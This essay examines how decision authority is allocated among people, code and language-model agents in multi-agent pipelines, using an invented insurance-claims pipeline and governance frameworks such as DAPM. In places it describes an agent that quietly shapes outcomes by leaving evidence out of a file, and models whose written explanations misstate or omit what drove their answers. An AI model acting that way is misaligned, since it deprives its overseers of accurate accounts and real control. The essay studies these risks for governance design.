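# Where decision authority should sit in multi-agent AI decision pipelines

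## What decision authority is and who can hold it

Decision authority is the right to make a decision that will be acted on. Among people it usually comes with a job. A bank loan officer, for example, can approve loans up to a certain sum but can only recommend larger ones. Organisations are now starting to use several AI agents together for this kind of work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a personnel agent that processes a new hire by coordinating with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up pay. The organisation may never have decided which of these agents has the authority to refuse the new employee access to a database. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that people specify the result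 they want from a long agent workflow much more explicitly than who may decide what along the way.

An agent, in this field, is a program built on a language model that chooses its own steps and can use tools, such as a database search or a payment interface. Ordinary automation follows a set plan. Agents cope with more variety, often, as Reid and colleagues note, at a cost in reliability and interpretability. A decision pipeline is a sequence of steps, carried out by agents, software or people, that turns a request into an action. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the pipeline decides, and a participant is any person, agent or program whose contribution to the action someone can identify. (Computer-security research often uses "principal" for every participant, which causes some confusion between the two literatures.)

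Authority is different from autonomy, the extent to which an agent works without a user's involvement, though the two are easy to confuse. A drafting agent can run all night unsupervised and still have no authority, because its draft binds no one. A ten-line program that blocks card payments has considerable authority, even though it has almost no autonomy.

### A claims pipeline

In this invented example, an insurer, the principal, receives a claim for 4,000 euros after a burst pipe ruins a kitchen floor. A collector agent gathers the policy, photographs, repair estimate and the customer's earlier claims into a file. An assessor agent reads the file and proposes a payment. A reviewer agent approves or refuses the proposal; under the insurer's rules, it has the final say on claims of this size. Payment code, an ordinary program, then transfers the money. A human claims manager is on duty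 and can take over any claim until the money leaves.

On the insurer's organisation chart this pipeline contains one decision, the reviewer's. In operation it contains at least six.

| Point in the pipeline | Question settled there | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Which documents enter the file, and when the file is complete | Collector agent |
| Assessment | Which policy clause applies, and what sum to propose | Assessor agent |
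| Review | Whether the proposal becomes a payment order | Reviewer agent |
| Call for help | Whether the claim reaches the manager at all | Any agent able to alert her, or the manager herself if she happens to look |
| Intervention | The outcome of a claim she takes over | Claims manager |
| Payment | Whether the order passes the coded checks on amount and account | Payment code, applying a rule that an employee wrote earlier |

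Before the claim arrived, the insurer's staff had also decided the order of the steps, the payment limit and the instructions to each agent.

### Informing, recommending, deciding, executing

The collector supplies information, the assessor recommends, the reviewer decides and the payment code executes. Management writers made these distinctions long before AI agents existed. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into initiation (producing proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation, and monitoring (measuring decision-makers' performance and rewarding them accordingly). RAPID, a tool from the consultancy Bain & Company that Bridgespan (2007) recommended for many types of organisation, separates recommending, giving input, agreeing, deciding and performing.

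The extra category in RAPID, agreeing, covers people whose approval the decision needs. *Decision Authorities*, a note by the company Informal Systems on its own practice, describes a similar scheme in which this role amounts to a veto. A veto is only part of decision authority. If the reviewer agent can approve or refuse a payment of 4,000 euros but cannot order one of 2,500, the assessor has limited the reviewer to two choices. Informal Systems likewise concludes that most of the power among its own staff lies with whoever makes the recommendation, because that person originates the proposals.

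An agent's job title is a poor guide to its authority. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, point out that a "critic" agent may find a serious flaw but have no right to stop the work. For each part of a system, they therefore separately record the activity, the actor who performs it, and the authority to turn the result into a consequential decision. They also treat authority as specific to an action, so different participants may hold the rights to propose, approve, stop and reassign.

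Nor is an approval step the same as control over the outcome. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, describe a bank in which a case handler can request compensation for a client and a payment reviewer can approve it. Neither act is the outcome, which is money in the client's account. If the bank gives the case handler direct access to the payment interface, the handler can produce that outcome alone, whatever the procedure manual prescribes about review. (The same researchers measured authority in coding agents and found that nominal settings did not map cleanly onto what each participant could bring about.)

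Fama and Jensen argue for keeping the four activities apart because people who initiate and carry out decisions, but bear little of the financial result, will drift from the owners' interests unless somebody else ratifies and monitors those decisions. They allow an exception for small firms, where one or two people have the relevant knowledge. Such a firm can let them do everything and protect itself by making them the owners. The insurer can't do this, because an assessor agent owns nothing and loses nothing when 4,000 euros go to the wrong person, so its remaining option is to separate the activities. The claims pipeline separates proposing from approving, but it has no monitoring step that compares what the insurer paid with what it owed. Fama and Jensen were explaining why corporations, partnerships and nonprofits survive in the form they do, so their argument applies to software only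 by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close.

### Formal and real authority

Herbert Simon (1951) held that a boss has authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss choose the worker's actions within some accepted range. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) divides authority into formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what the organisation decides. The holder of formal authority may lack real authority. In the paper's example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up.

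A superior can always overrule an employee's proposal, but she may know less about the options than the employee does. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if she hasn't studied the options and some are worse than doing nothing, choosing blind is dangerous. As long as the employee has studied them and their interests overlap reasonably well, her best course is to accept what the employee suggests. Rubber-stamping is therefore a sensible response to ignorance, and even a diligent superior may do it. Overload and urgency make it more common because they leave her less time to study the options herself.

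Suppose the insurer starts requiring the claims manager to confirm every payment. Formal authority moves to her, but if she has forty seconds per claim, real authority hardly moves, because she knows only what the agents have told her about each claim. In *Auditable Authority*, the technology consultant Townsend describes a less deliberate version of this, which he calls misrecognised authority. A fraud score looks like a decision and a generated policy draft looks like an approved policy, so people act on them although nobody granted the system the right to decide. Unlike Aghion and Tirole's superior, who defers after weighing her position, Townsend's organisation has not noticed that it is deferring. His account comes from consulting experience, and he does not measure how often this happens.

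An agent can also acquire real authority by choosing the evidence. Suppose the policy excludes damage caused by neglected maintenance, and a plumber wrote to the claimant a year earlier to warn that the pipe was about to fail. The collector leaves the letter out of the file. The assessor and the reviewer then reason without error, but the insurer pays 4,000 euros it did not owe. In effect, the collector made the decision. Zheng and colleagues note that a participant who controls which evidence or alternatives others see can shape a decision without any right of final approval. Mirsky and colleagues add that selective disclosure can change a decision even when every disclosed fact is true. The collector could also omit the letter unintentionally, for example by using a search that returns only the ten most recent documents.

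People are poor judges of this kind of influence. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who saw both AI summaries and user reviews. Participants were sceptical of the summaries and ranked them below the reviews, yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. The setting was quite different from claims handling, but asking the manager whether the agents' summary swayed her still looks like a weak way to find out who controlled the outcome.

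The other strong position is the last one before the action. Townsend argues that output close to the point of action has de facto authority because no later step examines it. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) provides some experimental support. It tested three language models of different sizes working on questions in sequence. When each model had only partial access to the earlier work, the chain scored 74 to 78 per cent on a general-knowledge test with either of the two larger models at the end. With the smallest model at the end, it scored 48 or 56 per cent, even though both larger models had already worked on the questions.

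"Last" has to mean last before the action, not last to speak. In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one discussed multiple-choice questions over four rounds, then settled the answer by majority vote. When the stronger and weaker models had given different answers alone and the group ended with one of those answers, the stronger model's answer won 79.8 per cent of the time if it spoke first and 58.8 per cent if it spoke last. So where a vote follows the discussion, the opening speaker has the advantage. The size of the advantage probably depends on the models and the set-up. In the debates that *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) analysed, members ended with the option they had started with in 92 to 97 per cent of cases, which leaves little room for influence.

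### Who or what can hold authority

**A person** can judge a case that no rule covers and can be held responsible by name for the result, but can give real attention to only a limited number of cases. Zheng and colleagues argue that a human approver must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and have the power to override the recommendation or escalate it. Otherwise approval may become a formality, and the approver may be blamed for outcomes outside their control. Mirsky and colleagues add that repeated requests wear people down, and that handing over a case achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it.

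**A language-model agent** can read a policyholder's rambling letter, compare it with photographs and assess a claim unlike any before it, at any hour. But it lacks inspectability, which requires that someone can trace a decision from inputs to output, explain it and reproduce it. The agent can give reasons on request, but Mirsky and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations can omit factors that influenced the answer. Townsend concludes that language models should only advise wherever an auditor or a court may want the decision path reconstructed. This argument is awkward because nobody can trace or reproduce a claims manager's judgement either, yet Townsend would give her authority in the same cases. She differs from the agent mainly in that she can be held accountable.

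**A coordinator** is an agent that divides the work, assigns it to other agents and assembles the result. It has the strengths and weaknesses of any language-model agent, but it also controls who sees what and which contributions reach the final version, so it tends to gain real authority even when its formal task is administrative. In the Virtual Lab, a research system that Zheng and colleagues describe, a "principal investigator" agent directs the scientist agents' discussions and coordinates their later work, while a human researcher sets the objective and can redirect the inquiry. The claims pipeline has no coordinator because its steps run in a fixed order.

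**Fixed code** gives the same output for the same input every time. The payment code can hold the authority to refuse any transfer above a limit, and an auditor can read the line that enforces the limit. But the code cannot recognise a case its author did not anticipate. The judgement in it is that author's, and the author may have left the company years ago.

**A statistical model with known weights** falls between code and judgement. In credit scoring, the standard example, the model multiplies each input by a published or recorded weight and adds up the results. Townsend notes that such models already hold authority over loan approvals, credit limits and interest rates, and that a lender can show a regulator how an applicant's details led to a refusal. The insurer could let a model of this kind decide which claims look fraudulent, but the model could not take account of the plumber's letter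 unless somebody had made "prior warning" one of its inputs. A model with known weights can still apply an unfair rule, though the rule is easier to find.

**A vote** holds authority in a slightly different sense because it is a procedure. No member can decide alone, which protects against one member's error if the members err independently. The insurer could replace its reviewer with three reviewers and pay when two agree. But a majority does not show which evidence supports its answer or why it rejected the opposing view. Mirsky and colleagues find the same weakness when a language model acts as judge. Somebody must also choose the voters, the question and the order of discussion.

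### Applying a framework and testing one

A placement framework is a set of categories and rules for deciding which of these holders should settle which question. For example, MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* sorts business decisions by ambiguity and risk and recommends a division of labour between people and AI for each combination. The scheme is based on thirty interviews with executives at nine companies, and the paper uses one of those companies, a New Zealand telecommunications provider, to illustrate it.

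One use of such a framework is to describe an existing pipeline in its terms. Zheng and colleagues do this for three scientific systems, listing activity, actor and authority for each. This is useful in practice because an analyst who described the claims pipeline this way would soon ask who decides that the file is complete, a question the insurer might never have considered. But a framework that describes a pipeline neatly can still lead to bad advice about it, and Zheng and colleagues state that nobody has yet tested their framework's proposed relationships in real scientific settings.

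Testing the advice means comparing an organisation's decisions with and without it to see whether following it improves them. The insurer could run the same thousand old claims through the same agents twice, once with the reviewer's decision final and once with the manager's, and count wrongful payments, wrongful refusals, hours and cost. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the model and total computing budget comparable in such tests, and counting the computation an added critic uses against that budget, because the extra computation may otherwise explain the gain. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) reports such an experiment on two agent teams that differed in exactly one authority link.

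Practitioners' reports blur the distinction. Townsend (2026), in *4+1*, presents a project in Vail, Colorado, as "field validation". The town put four AI applications into use in about three months. This shows that a town can build a system along these lines, but not how the placement of authority affected the result, because there was no comparison town that placed it differently and Vail also had particular suppliers, its own data centre and a supportive town manager. His account of his own writing has the same limit. After a model upgrade, he accepted more of the model's drafts with fewer revisions. Output rose and readers' engagement fell, and he attributes the fall to authority slipping from him to the model. He may well be right, but one writer's before-and-after record cannot separate that shift from everything else that changed with the upgrade.

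## Assigning authority by the kind of decision

Many frameworks assign authority according to how much judgement a decision needs, whether anyone may later have to explain it and how bad a mistake would be. This approach comes from research on automation, where engineers had to divide work between an operator and a machine long before machines could read text.

### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people control remote underwater vehicles and how that control changes as automation increases. No robot could yet do one-off undersea jobs alone, and unreliable equipment was very costly at sea. The practical course was to add modest computer aids, leave planning and decisions with people, and hand over more to computers as they improved. The report is the usual source for a ten-level scale that runs from a person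 doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone.

MITRE, an American research organisation, gives a shorter scale in a paper on aviation. Its five levels run from least to most automated: the person decides and acts alone; the system suggests; the system decides and acts if the person agrees; it decides and acts unless the person vetoes it; and it does everything. The difference between agreement and veto matters when, for example, the insurer's claims manager is at lunch. A system that needs her agreement holds the claim until she responds, while a system she can only veto goes ahead and pays it.

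A single level of automation is crude for a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore sets a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The insurer could automate information gathering and payment almost completely, automate much of the analysis, and leave the choice to the manager. Designers using the model first consider the effects on the operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

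The collector agent that left the plumber's warning letter out of the file shows a limit of this scheme. Formally, the manager would still make the choice, at a low level of automation, but the highly automated step before it would have determined what she could sensibly choose. Such models also may not describe what operators do in complex systems, a concern that the human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning share with Kaber. They want research to move away from constrained artificial situations and towards the problems that designers of real systems face.

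### The Decision Authority Placement Model

Levels of automation presuppose that a designer picks one, but Townsend, the consultant who proposed the idea of misrecognised authority, thinks many organisations never do. His Decision Authority Placement Model (DAPM), published in December 2025, describes four conditions. A product team may hold authority within set limits, or a platform team and a governance function may hold it jointly. Authority may also be "unplaced", so that software defaults decide, or "contested", so that several parties claim it and have no way to settle the dispute. He rates the first two conditions as manageable and the others as high and critical risks.

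A later companion document turns this diagnosis into a design procedure. The first step is to decide whether the job needs a language model at all. Townsend would use fixed code wherever it can do the job. Filling in a form from a document, for example, is mostly matching text to a template, and a language model does this more slowly, costs more, and occasionally invents a value. If a statistical model with known weights already does the job, he would keep it and use the language model to look for patterns it misses. Staff can then add those patterns as inputs or adjust the weights, so the language model helps improve the decisions but doesn't make them. Only the remaining work, which is ambiguous or novel, goes to a language model. For the insurer, a database lookup can confirm that the policy was in force on the day of the leak, while interpreting the plumber's letter would go to a language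 model.

The next step is to find what he calls hidden decision domains. These are properties of the outcome that the old process guaranteed only because people did the work, and that nobody wrote down. In his example, which predates AI, a company's software teams had shared a mainframe for 25 years when management gave each team its own virtual copy to speed up their work. Defects rose and delivery slowed because the teams stopped coordinating their testing, which sharing the machine had forced them to do.

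Townsend expects the same when an agent takes over from a person, and the likely losses are attitude to risk, tone of voice and, above all, culture. He would have the organisation list these properties beforehand and assign authority over each. "It doesn't matter here" is an acceptable answer, provided somebody has given it. For example, the insurer's experienced claims handlers may always have telephoned a customer before refusing a claim, though no rule required it. An assessor agent won't do so unless somebody remembers to tell it to. Listing these properties is probably the most useful step in the procedure and also the hardest to complete, because there is no way to know whether a list of unnamed things is finished.

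Each decision on the list then gets one of three grades according to how much inspectability it needs:

- **Low**, as with drafts, internal content ranking and noncritical routing. An agent may decide.
- **Medium**, as with fraud scores that trigger action at a threshold. The agent recommends, and code or a model with known weights settles the matter within set limits.
- **High**, as with access rights, financial approvals and clinical decisions that affect patients. The agent only advises, and a person or an inspectable system decides.

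To grade a decision, Townsend asks what an auditor would want to see. Most companies, he says, would not let an AI silently create and enforce a firewall rule, even an excellent one, because auditors look for an approved policy, a change record and an accountable owner. One weakness of the test is that a decision's potential for harm doesn't always match the need to explain it. If an agent decides which flooded households the insurer visits first, a poor ordering could leave a family in a wet house for weeks, and an auditor might never ask about it. MIT CISR's scheme, which sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk, would be more likely to catch this.

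The grade also depends on where in the workflow the agent's output is used. As the previous section described, output near the point of action has authority in practice, so it needs a firmer boundary. The designer should also state how far down the pipeline an agent's output may be used, and reconsider the grade if it starts being used later than that.

### An authority matrix for the claims pipeline

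Townsend records the results in a matrix with a row for each decision. The matrix below applies his columns to the invented insurer. Two of the grades come from his examples, where he rates threshold-based fraud scoring as medium and financial approvals as high. The other grades are judgement calls.

| Decision | What does the work | Who or what decides | Who or what advises | Who answers for it | Inspectability needed |
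|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which documents enter the file | Fixed code | Code, which includes everything held on the policy | Collector agent, which ranks and summarises | Head of claims | Medium |
| Whether the claim looks fraudulent | Model with known weights | The model, at a set threshold | Language model, which suggests new inputs between revisions | Head of fraud | Medium |
| Whether the policy covers the damage | Person, with agents reading the file | Claims manager | Assessor and reviewer agents | Claims manager | High |
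| How much to pay | Price table | Code within the table, manager outside it | Assessor agent | Head of claims | High |
| Whether to telephone before refusing (hidden) | Person | Claims manager | Nobody | Head of claims | Medium |
| How to word the internal summary | Language model | Collector agent | Nobody | Head of claims | Low |
| Whether the money leaves | Fixed code | Payment code | Nobody | Finance director | High |

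The exercise changes the reviewer agent's role on claims of this size from making the final decision to advising. The collector can no longer omit the plumber's letter, but it can still rank it fortieth.

It also sends every coverage question to the manager, which again leaves her about forty seconds per claim at 700 claims a day. Townsend anticipates this. He thinks organisations should design the rate of exceptions and, if too many cases reach people, improve their rules before hiring more reviewers. So the insurer might write a rule that pays automatically when the leak was sudden, the price is within the table and nobody had warned the customer. The rule is fully traceable, but at that volume a language model has to read the customer's correspondence and report whether it contains a warning. The matrix would list this model, the collector, as an adviser, yet its answer would settle the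 payment. The insurer could inspect the rule but not how the model reached its answer, so it would have a clear record of little beyond the last step.

The procedure ends with the hand-offs between advisers and deciders, where Townsend believes most operational failures occur. When an agent passes a recommendation to a person, the person may rubber-stamp it, so the agent should supply the basis for its recommendation and the person should check the hidden properties as well as the obvious ones. When an agent passes a recommendation to code, it may be broader than the policy the code was written to enforce, so the designer has to specify what the code may settle and what must go to a person. Code can also send people too many exceptions. An agent may also learn from human decisions that were compromises. If the manager pays a doubtful claim to end a dispute, the insurer should label that payment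 so that the assessor does not treat it as a precedent.

### Drift, and the evidence for the model

Misrecognised authority, in which people act on a score or a draft as though somebody had authorised it, can happen on the first day. The companion's other failure mode, capability-driven drift, happens more slowly, as an agent improves. At first the agent helps an employee do the work. Later the agent does the work and the employee reviews it, and eventually the employee merely approves it. Each change saves time, and nobody ever decides to transfer authority. Townsend adds that the process reinforces itself, because people who stop exercising a judgement lose the ability to notice that it has gone.

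Townsend says this happened in his own writing after a model upgrade. He responded by marking the model's drafts as intermediate and restricting its influence on final text, but he let it co-author documents in which structure mattered more than voice. He concludes that every capability upgrade should prompt a review of who decides what.

Some drift may be reasonable, though, just as rubber-stamping can be in Aghion and Tirole's model. If the assessor agent's error rate falls from five per cent to half a per cent, the manager probably should spend less time on its proposals. Townsend could answer that he objects to transfers of authority that nobody decided to make, and that an organisation may cede authority on purpose where the decision permits it. That is fair, but it gives the insurer no way to judge how much more it should defer to a better agent.

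DAPM is a practitioner's framework, argued from cases. Townsend draws on more than 25 years in enterprise technology and on private discussions with executives, some of them at roundtables sponsored by technology vendors. He cites papers by two vendors as evidence of independent adoption, although the vendors produced them in collaboration with his firm. One reports that engineers traced semiconductor defects in hours instead of days, but this result is for a whole system, and no one compared it with the same system under a different placement of authority. Townsend also cites the consultancy McKinsey, which agrees that organisations must establish who is accountable when an agent acts, but agreement that the question matters is weak evidence for either one's answer.

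His writings are also inconsistent about joint authority between a platform and a governance function. The manual calls it manageable, with a risk of bottlenecks, while the companion calls it structurally non-viable in complex domains because human escalation cannot keep up with frequent decisions. Only the companion's view supports his preference for code over human review.

### Checking who really decides

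A matrix that is correct when somebody fills it in can be wrong a year later. Shariff (2026) addresses this problem in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, arguing that an organisation represents authority in five places, usually under different teams, and that it cannot safely delegate a decision to an agent unless all five agree.

In the claims case, the social domain covers whom people actually obey. Staff may still ring the previous claims manager about difficult claims after she has moved to another department. The business domain covers what terms mean. If a customer bears the first 300 euros of any loss, a 4,200-euro claim is above a 4,000-euro limit when the claims department counts the repair bill, but below it when the finance department counts the 3,900-euro payment. The process domain holds the written procedure, and the machine domain holds the permissions that software enforces,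 which may still list the old manager. The real-world domain is what the decision changes, here the kitchen floor and the customer's bank balance. An agent set up from the software permissions alone would send difficult claims to the wrong person and could not detect the mistake.

Shariff records each grant of authority as six elements: who acts, what they may do, to what, within which scope, on what justification, and how far actual authority departs from documented authority. He calls the last element the DNA-Coefficient. It is zero when the two match, and a separate marker gives the direction of any gap. The score would draw on a comparison of recorded approvers with the people who drove past decisions, an analysis of who communicates with whom, and interviews about whom people would consult. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm a score before anyone used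 it. At run time, an agent could look up the score and escalate if the gap was large.

The idea fits well with DAPM, which specifies where authority should go but, apart from an occasional review, has little means of detecting that it has gone elsewhere. Shariff also applies his scheme to the people who write an agent's objectives and permissions, and recommends that someone outside the technology department audit them. But he gives no weights for combining the three sources, and he states that none of his instruments has been tested empirically. A pilot in a single organisation is planned.

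Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, measure autonomy instead of authority, task by task. They count the total number of tasks *N*, the tasks the agent created for itself *N<sub>I</sub>*, and the tasks on which it consulted somebody *N<sub>C</sub>*. The score is

AS = *w*₁(*N<sub>I</sub>*/*N*) + *w*₂(1 − *N<sub>C</sub>*/*N*),

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to one. If the assessor handles ten tasks on a claim, created six of them and consulted the manager on two, then with equal weights it scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

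An insurer could compute this score continuously from its logs, and a rising score would be an early sign of drift. But every task counts equally toward the score, so an assessor that asks the manager about nine trivial points and decides the coverage question alone will look closely supervised.

To test the measure, Trumpler and colleagues ran 240 simulations of the beer game, a standard exercise in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer manage stock with delayed information. Language-model agents played all four firms. The researchers varied one firm's instructions across five levels, from leaving the user in charge to acting fully independently, and kept the other three at the middle level. Higher autonomy scores went with lower costs for the distributor (p = 0.028) and higher costs for the retailer (p = 0.018), but the relationship was not statistically significant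 for the factory or the wholesaler. Scores bunched at the high end, with a mean of 0.83, even though each level had the same number of runs, so telling an agent that the user is in charge may limit its autonomy less than intended.

The researchers suggest that firms near the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight. Their experiment can't support this, because the "user" was a function that approved every request. They designed it this way to keep the effect of consultation constant, so consulting never brought in new information or stopped a bad order. The runs show how an agent's working style relates to cost in one simulated game, but not whether moving authority to a person would have helped.

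### When no single step contains the decision

A matrix with one row per decision assumes that somebody can point to the decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that this fails when agents divide up work for themselves. He calls the problem decision diffusion. A coordinator splits a goal into parts and delegates them to agents, which may delegate further, and then it combines what comes back. The decision is then a directed acyclic graph, a set of sub-decisions joined by one-way arrows that never loop back. (The agents may well go round in circles while working, but a record of their steps laid out in time does not.)

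Suppose the insurer replaced its fixed pipeline with such a coordinator. One agent investigates the cause of the leak and reports that it was "probably sudden". The coordinator drops the "probably" when it briefs the agent that interprets the policy. That agent correctly finds that the policy covers sudden leaks, a third prices the floor, and the insurer pays without any step at which the uncertain cause was deliberately accepted.

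To show how much this matters for accountability, Solozobov lists six kinds of evidence a reviewer would need: the context of the decision, its logic, its thresholds, signs of its quality, a record of overrides and escalations, and a reliable order of events. He rates whether each of four types of system produces that evidence without extra logging or analysis.

| Type of system | Share of the six fully available | Share if partial availability counts as half |
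|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Machine learning with human review | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Multi-agent system with delegation | 0.00 | 0.17 |

These numbers are Solozobov's own ratings of types of system, not measurements of working deployments, and he describes empirical validation as future work. But the ordering stays the same under most changes to individual ratings. The zero applies only to systems in which a coordinator breaks up goals and delegates freely. Agents with fixed delegation and a pre-specified set of actions may have only some of the same problems, so the insurer's fixed-order pipeline is better placed than the last row suggests.

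To fix this, he proposes that every agent log the task it received, the constraints it checked, what it delegated and what it returned, with identifiers linking each log to its parent. He thinks this would improve the evidence on four of the six points, though none would become fully available. It also depends on every agent cooperating, and a customer can't force an outside vendor to open its model to inspection.

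The best reply available to DAPM is in a later chapter of the manual, where Townsend separates the agent that does the work from a controller that governs it. The controller decides when the work is finished, whether there is enough evidence to act and when to call a person. It sees every tool call and result and applies criteria written before the run, and a person can overrule it. However widely the sub-decisions spread, they all have to pass through a point where one holder says yes or no. Townsend reached this design after an experiment called OpenClaw. He reports that agents failed in it because they had to judge their own work, but he gives no failure rates.

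A controller in the insurer's system could require written evidence of the cause before any payment, and that would have caught the missing "probably". It would not catch an error that its criteria did not anticipate. There is a further difficulty in that Townsend wants the controller to be a separate model instance with its own instructions. If that means another language model, his own rules forbid it to hold authority over a financial approval. The reply works better if code applies the controller's criteria, but then somebody has to reduce "enough evidence" to something code can check. (Using language models as judges raises problems of its own, which belong with combined judgements.)

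### Stated reasoning as a record

DAPM's ban on agents holding authority in high-grade decisions relies on the premise that nobody can inspect a language model's decision path. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the insurer could file that text with each claim. If the text faithfully described how the model reached its answer, the case for the ban would be much weaker.

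A model's stated reason for a decision may not be the real one. Solozobov warns that models can rationalise after the fact, citing constraints that did not affect the output. Mirsky and colleagues, as the previous section noted, cite evidence that explanations can also omit factors that did influence the answer. Solozobov does not measure how often stated reasons are wrong, and the frequency matters a great deal because a rationale that is accurate 99 times in a hundred might be better than what most organisations have now.

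He would accept a model's rationale as evidence only if something independent supports it, such as a coded check that the agent passed. For example, a log could prove that the assessor retrieved the exclusion for neglected maintenance. This would expose an assessor that cited a clause it had never opened, but it would not show that the clause determined the answer. The insurer could also rerun the claim without the plumber's letter. If the assessor still refuses to pay, the letter was not needed for the refusal, even if the written reasons cite it. Enough reruns would show how the assessor usually decides, though they would still leave some doubt about any individual claim.

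"Inspectable" also combines several tests that language models fail to different degrees. The first three are tracing, explaining and reproducing a decision, and Townsend adds a fourth, showing that the decision did not depend on anything improper. Reproducing a decision depends partly on engineering. Solozobov gives conventional machine learning full marks for its decision logic because stored weights return the same output for the same input, even though nobody can read those weights as rules. An insurer could partly meet the same standard by keeping its own copy of a language model and switching off random sampling, but not by renting a model that the vendor may update at any time.

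The strongest reply for Townsend rests on the last of the four tests and on who bears the burden of proof. If a customer alleges that the insurer refused her claim because of her surname, the insurer may have to show that it didn't. If it used a scoring model, it can produce the list of inputs and weights, but if a language model read her letter, surname included, it has only billions of parameters and a paragraph of reasons that may not be the real ones. Townsend accepts that the language model might assess risk better but thinks the gain may not justify the regulatory exposure. That is plausible for lending and insurance, but he doesn't quantify the gain or the exposure, so an insurer would have to estimate for itself how many wrong refusals it is accepting in exchange for a clearer record.

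### How traceable people are

Human decisions may be no easier to trace than a model's, although sending high-grade decisions to people seems to assume that they are. As noted earlier, nobody can trace a claims manager's judgement, and records can be poor even on who decided. Shariff gives an invented but realistic example of a company whose policy requires a regional director to approve large discounts. Sales staff get urgent deals approved by telephone or email and complete the official entry afterwards. They also keep consulting the previous director, who no longer has authority over prices. The audit trail shows the approvals that the policy requires, but it is wrong about who decided and when.

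Solozobov's ratings also count against the assumption. He rates machine learning with human review below machine learning with rules, because a rule leaves a record of what triggered it, while a reviewer's criteria are discretionary. He adds that the record of a human override cannot show whether the reviewer thought about the case or just clicked. Neither he nor Shariff measured how traceable real human decisions are, so the comparison with language models still rests on argument on both sides.

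Townsend has a better answer than his three grades suggest. He says that where a decision must be traceable, code or an inspectable model may be a better holder of authority than a human reviewer. He recommends people when the decision needs judgement that nobody can codify, or when somebody must be personally accountable. On this reading, the manager decides coverage because she can weigh an ambiguous letter and answer for the result, and she does not need to be more transparent than the assessor agent.

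With this reply, he can no longer exclude agents from such decisions for opacity alone. He has to argue instead that nobody can hold an agent to account, or that its judgement is worse, and the second may change with the next model. The reply also leaves the insurer without an adequate record for the coverage decision, which the matrix grades as high. The payment code could block payment until the manager has entered the clause and the documents she relied on. That would at least stop her from filling in the approval afterwards, although her stated reasons could be rationalisations too.

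## Giving authority to whoever knows more

Sorting decisions by risk and inspectability leaves out who knows most about each one. Suppose the insurer also employs a loss adjuster, who inspects damaged homes. He has seen the ruined kitchen and knows far more about the floor than the claims manager does. That is a strong reason to let him settle the claim, but he may want something different from the insurer. He has to face the customer, which makes him generous, and he prefers a contractor who answers the phone but charges more. Letting him decide puts his knowledge to use but also lets his preferences shape the settlement. If the manager decides instead, she can use only what he bothers to find out and chooses to tell her.

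Economists studied this problem between human managers and employees for decades. Some of their models are about whether the employee will make the effort to become informed. In others, he is already informed, and the issue is whether he will tell the truth.

### Authority and the incentive to find out

Aghion and Tirole built their model around effort. A superior and an employee can carry out at most one of several projects, which look alike at first. For the insurer, these might be ways of settling the claim, such as repairing the boards, replacing the floor or paying cash. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the employee's favourite is worth *b* to him. If his favourite goes ahead, she gets α*B* on average, and if hers goes ahead, he gets β*b*. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far their interests overlap.

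The employee and the superior can each try to learn what the projects are worth. The employee succeeds with probability *e* at a private cost *g<sub>A</sub>*(*e*), and the superior succeeds with probability *E* at a cost *g<sub>P</sub>*(*E*). The employee's wage is fixed, and nobody can describe the projects in a contract beforehand, so the two can only agree on who will choose.

| Who holds formal authority | Superior's payoff | Employee's payoff |
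|---|---|---|
| Superior | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g<sub>P</sub>*(*E*) | *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g<sub>A</sub>*(*e*) |
| Employee | *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g<sub>P</sub>*(*E*) | *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g<sub>A</sub>*(*e*) |

When the superior holds authority, she picks her favourite project if she is informed. If only the employee is informed, she rubber-stamps his proposal. When the employee holds authority, he picks his own favourite if he is informed and takes her suggestion if only she is. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

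With effort held fixed, who has authority matters only when both are informed, which happens with probability *Ee*. The superior then loses (1 − α)*B* by delegating. If effort never changed, she would have no reason to delegate in this basic version of the model.

But the employee works harder when he has authority. When his boss can overrule him, his marginal gain from a higher chance of learning is (1 − *E*)*b*, because his discovery goes unused whenever she is informed. When he decides, that gain rises to (1 − β*E*)*b*.

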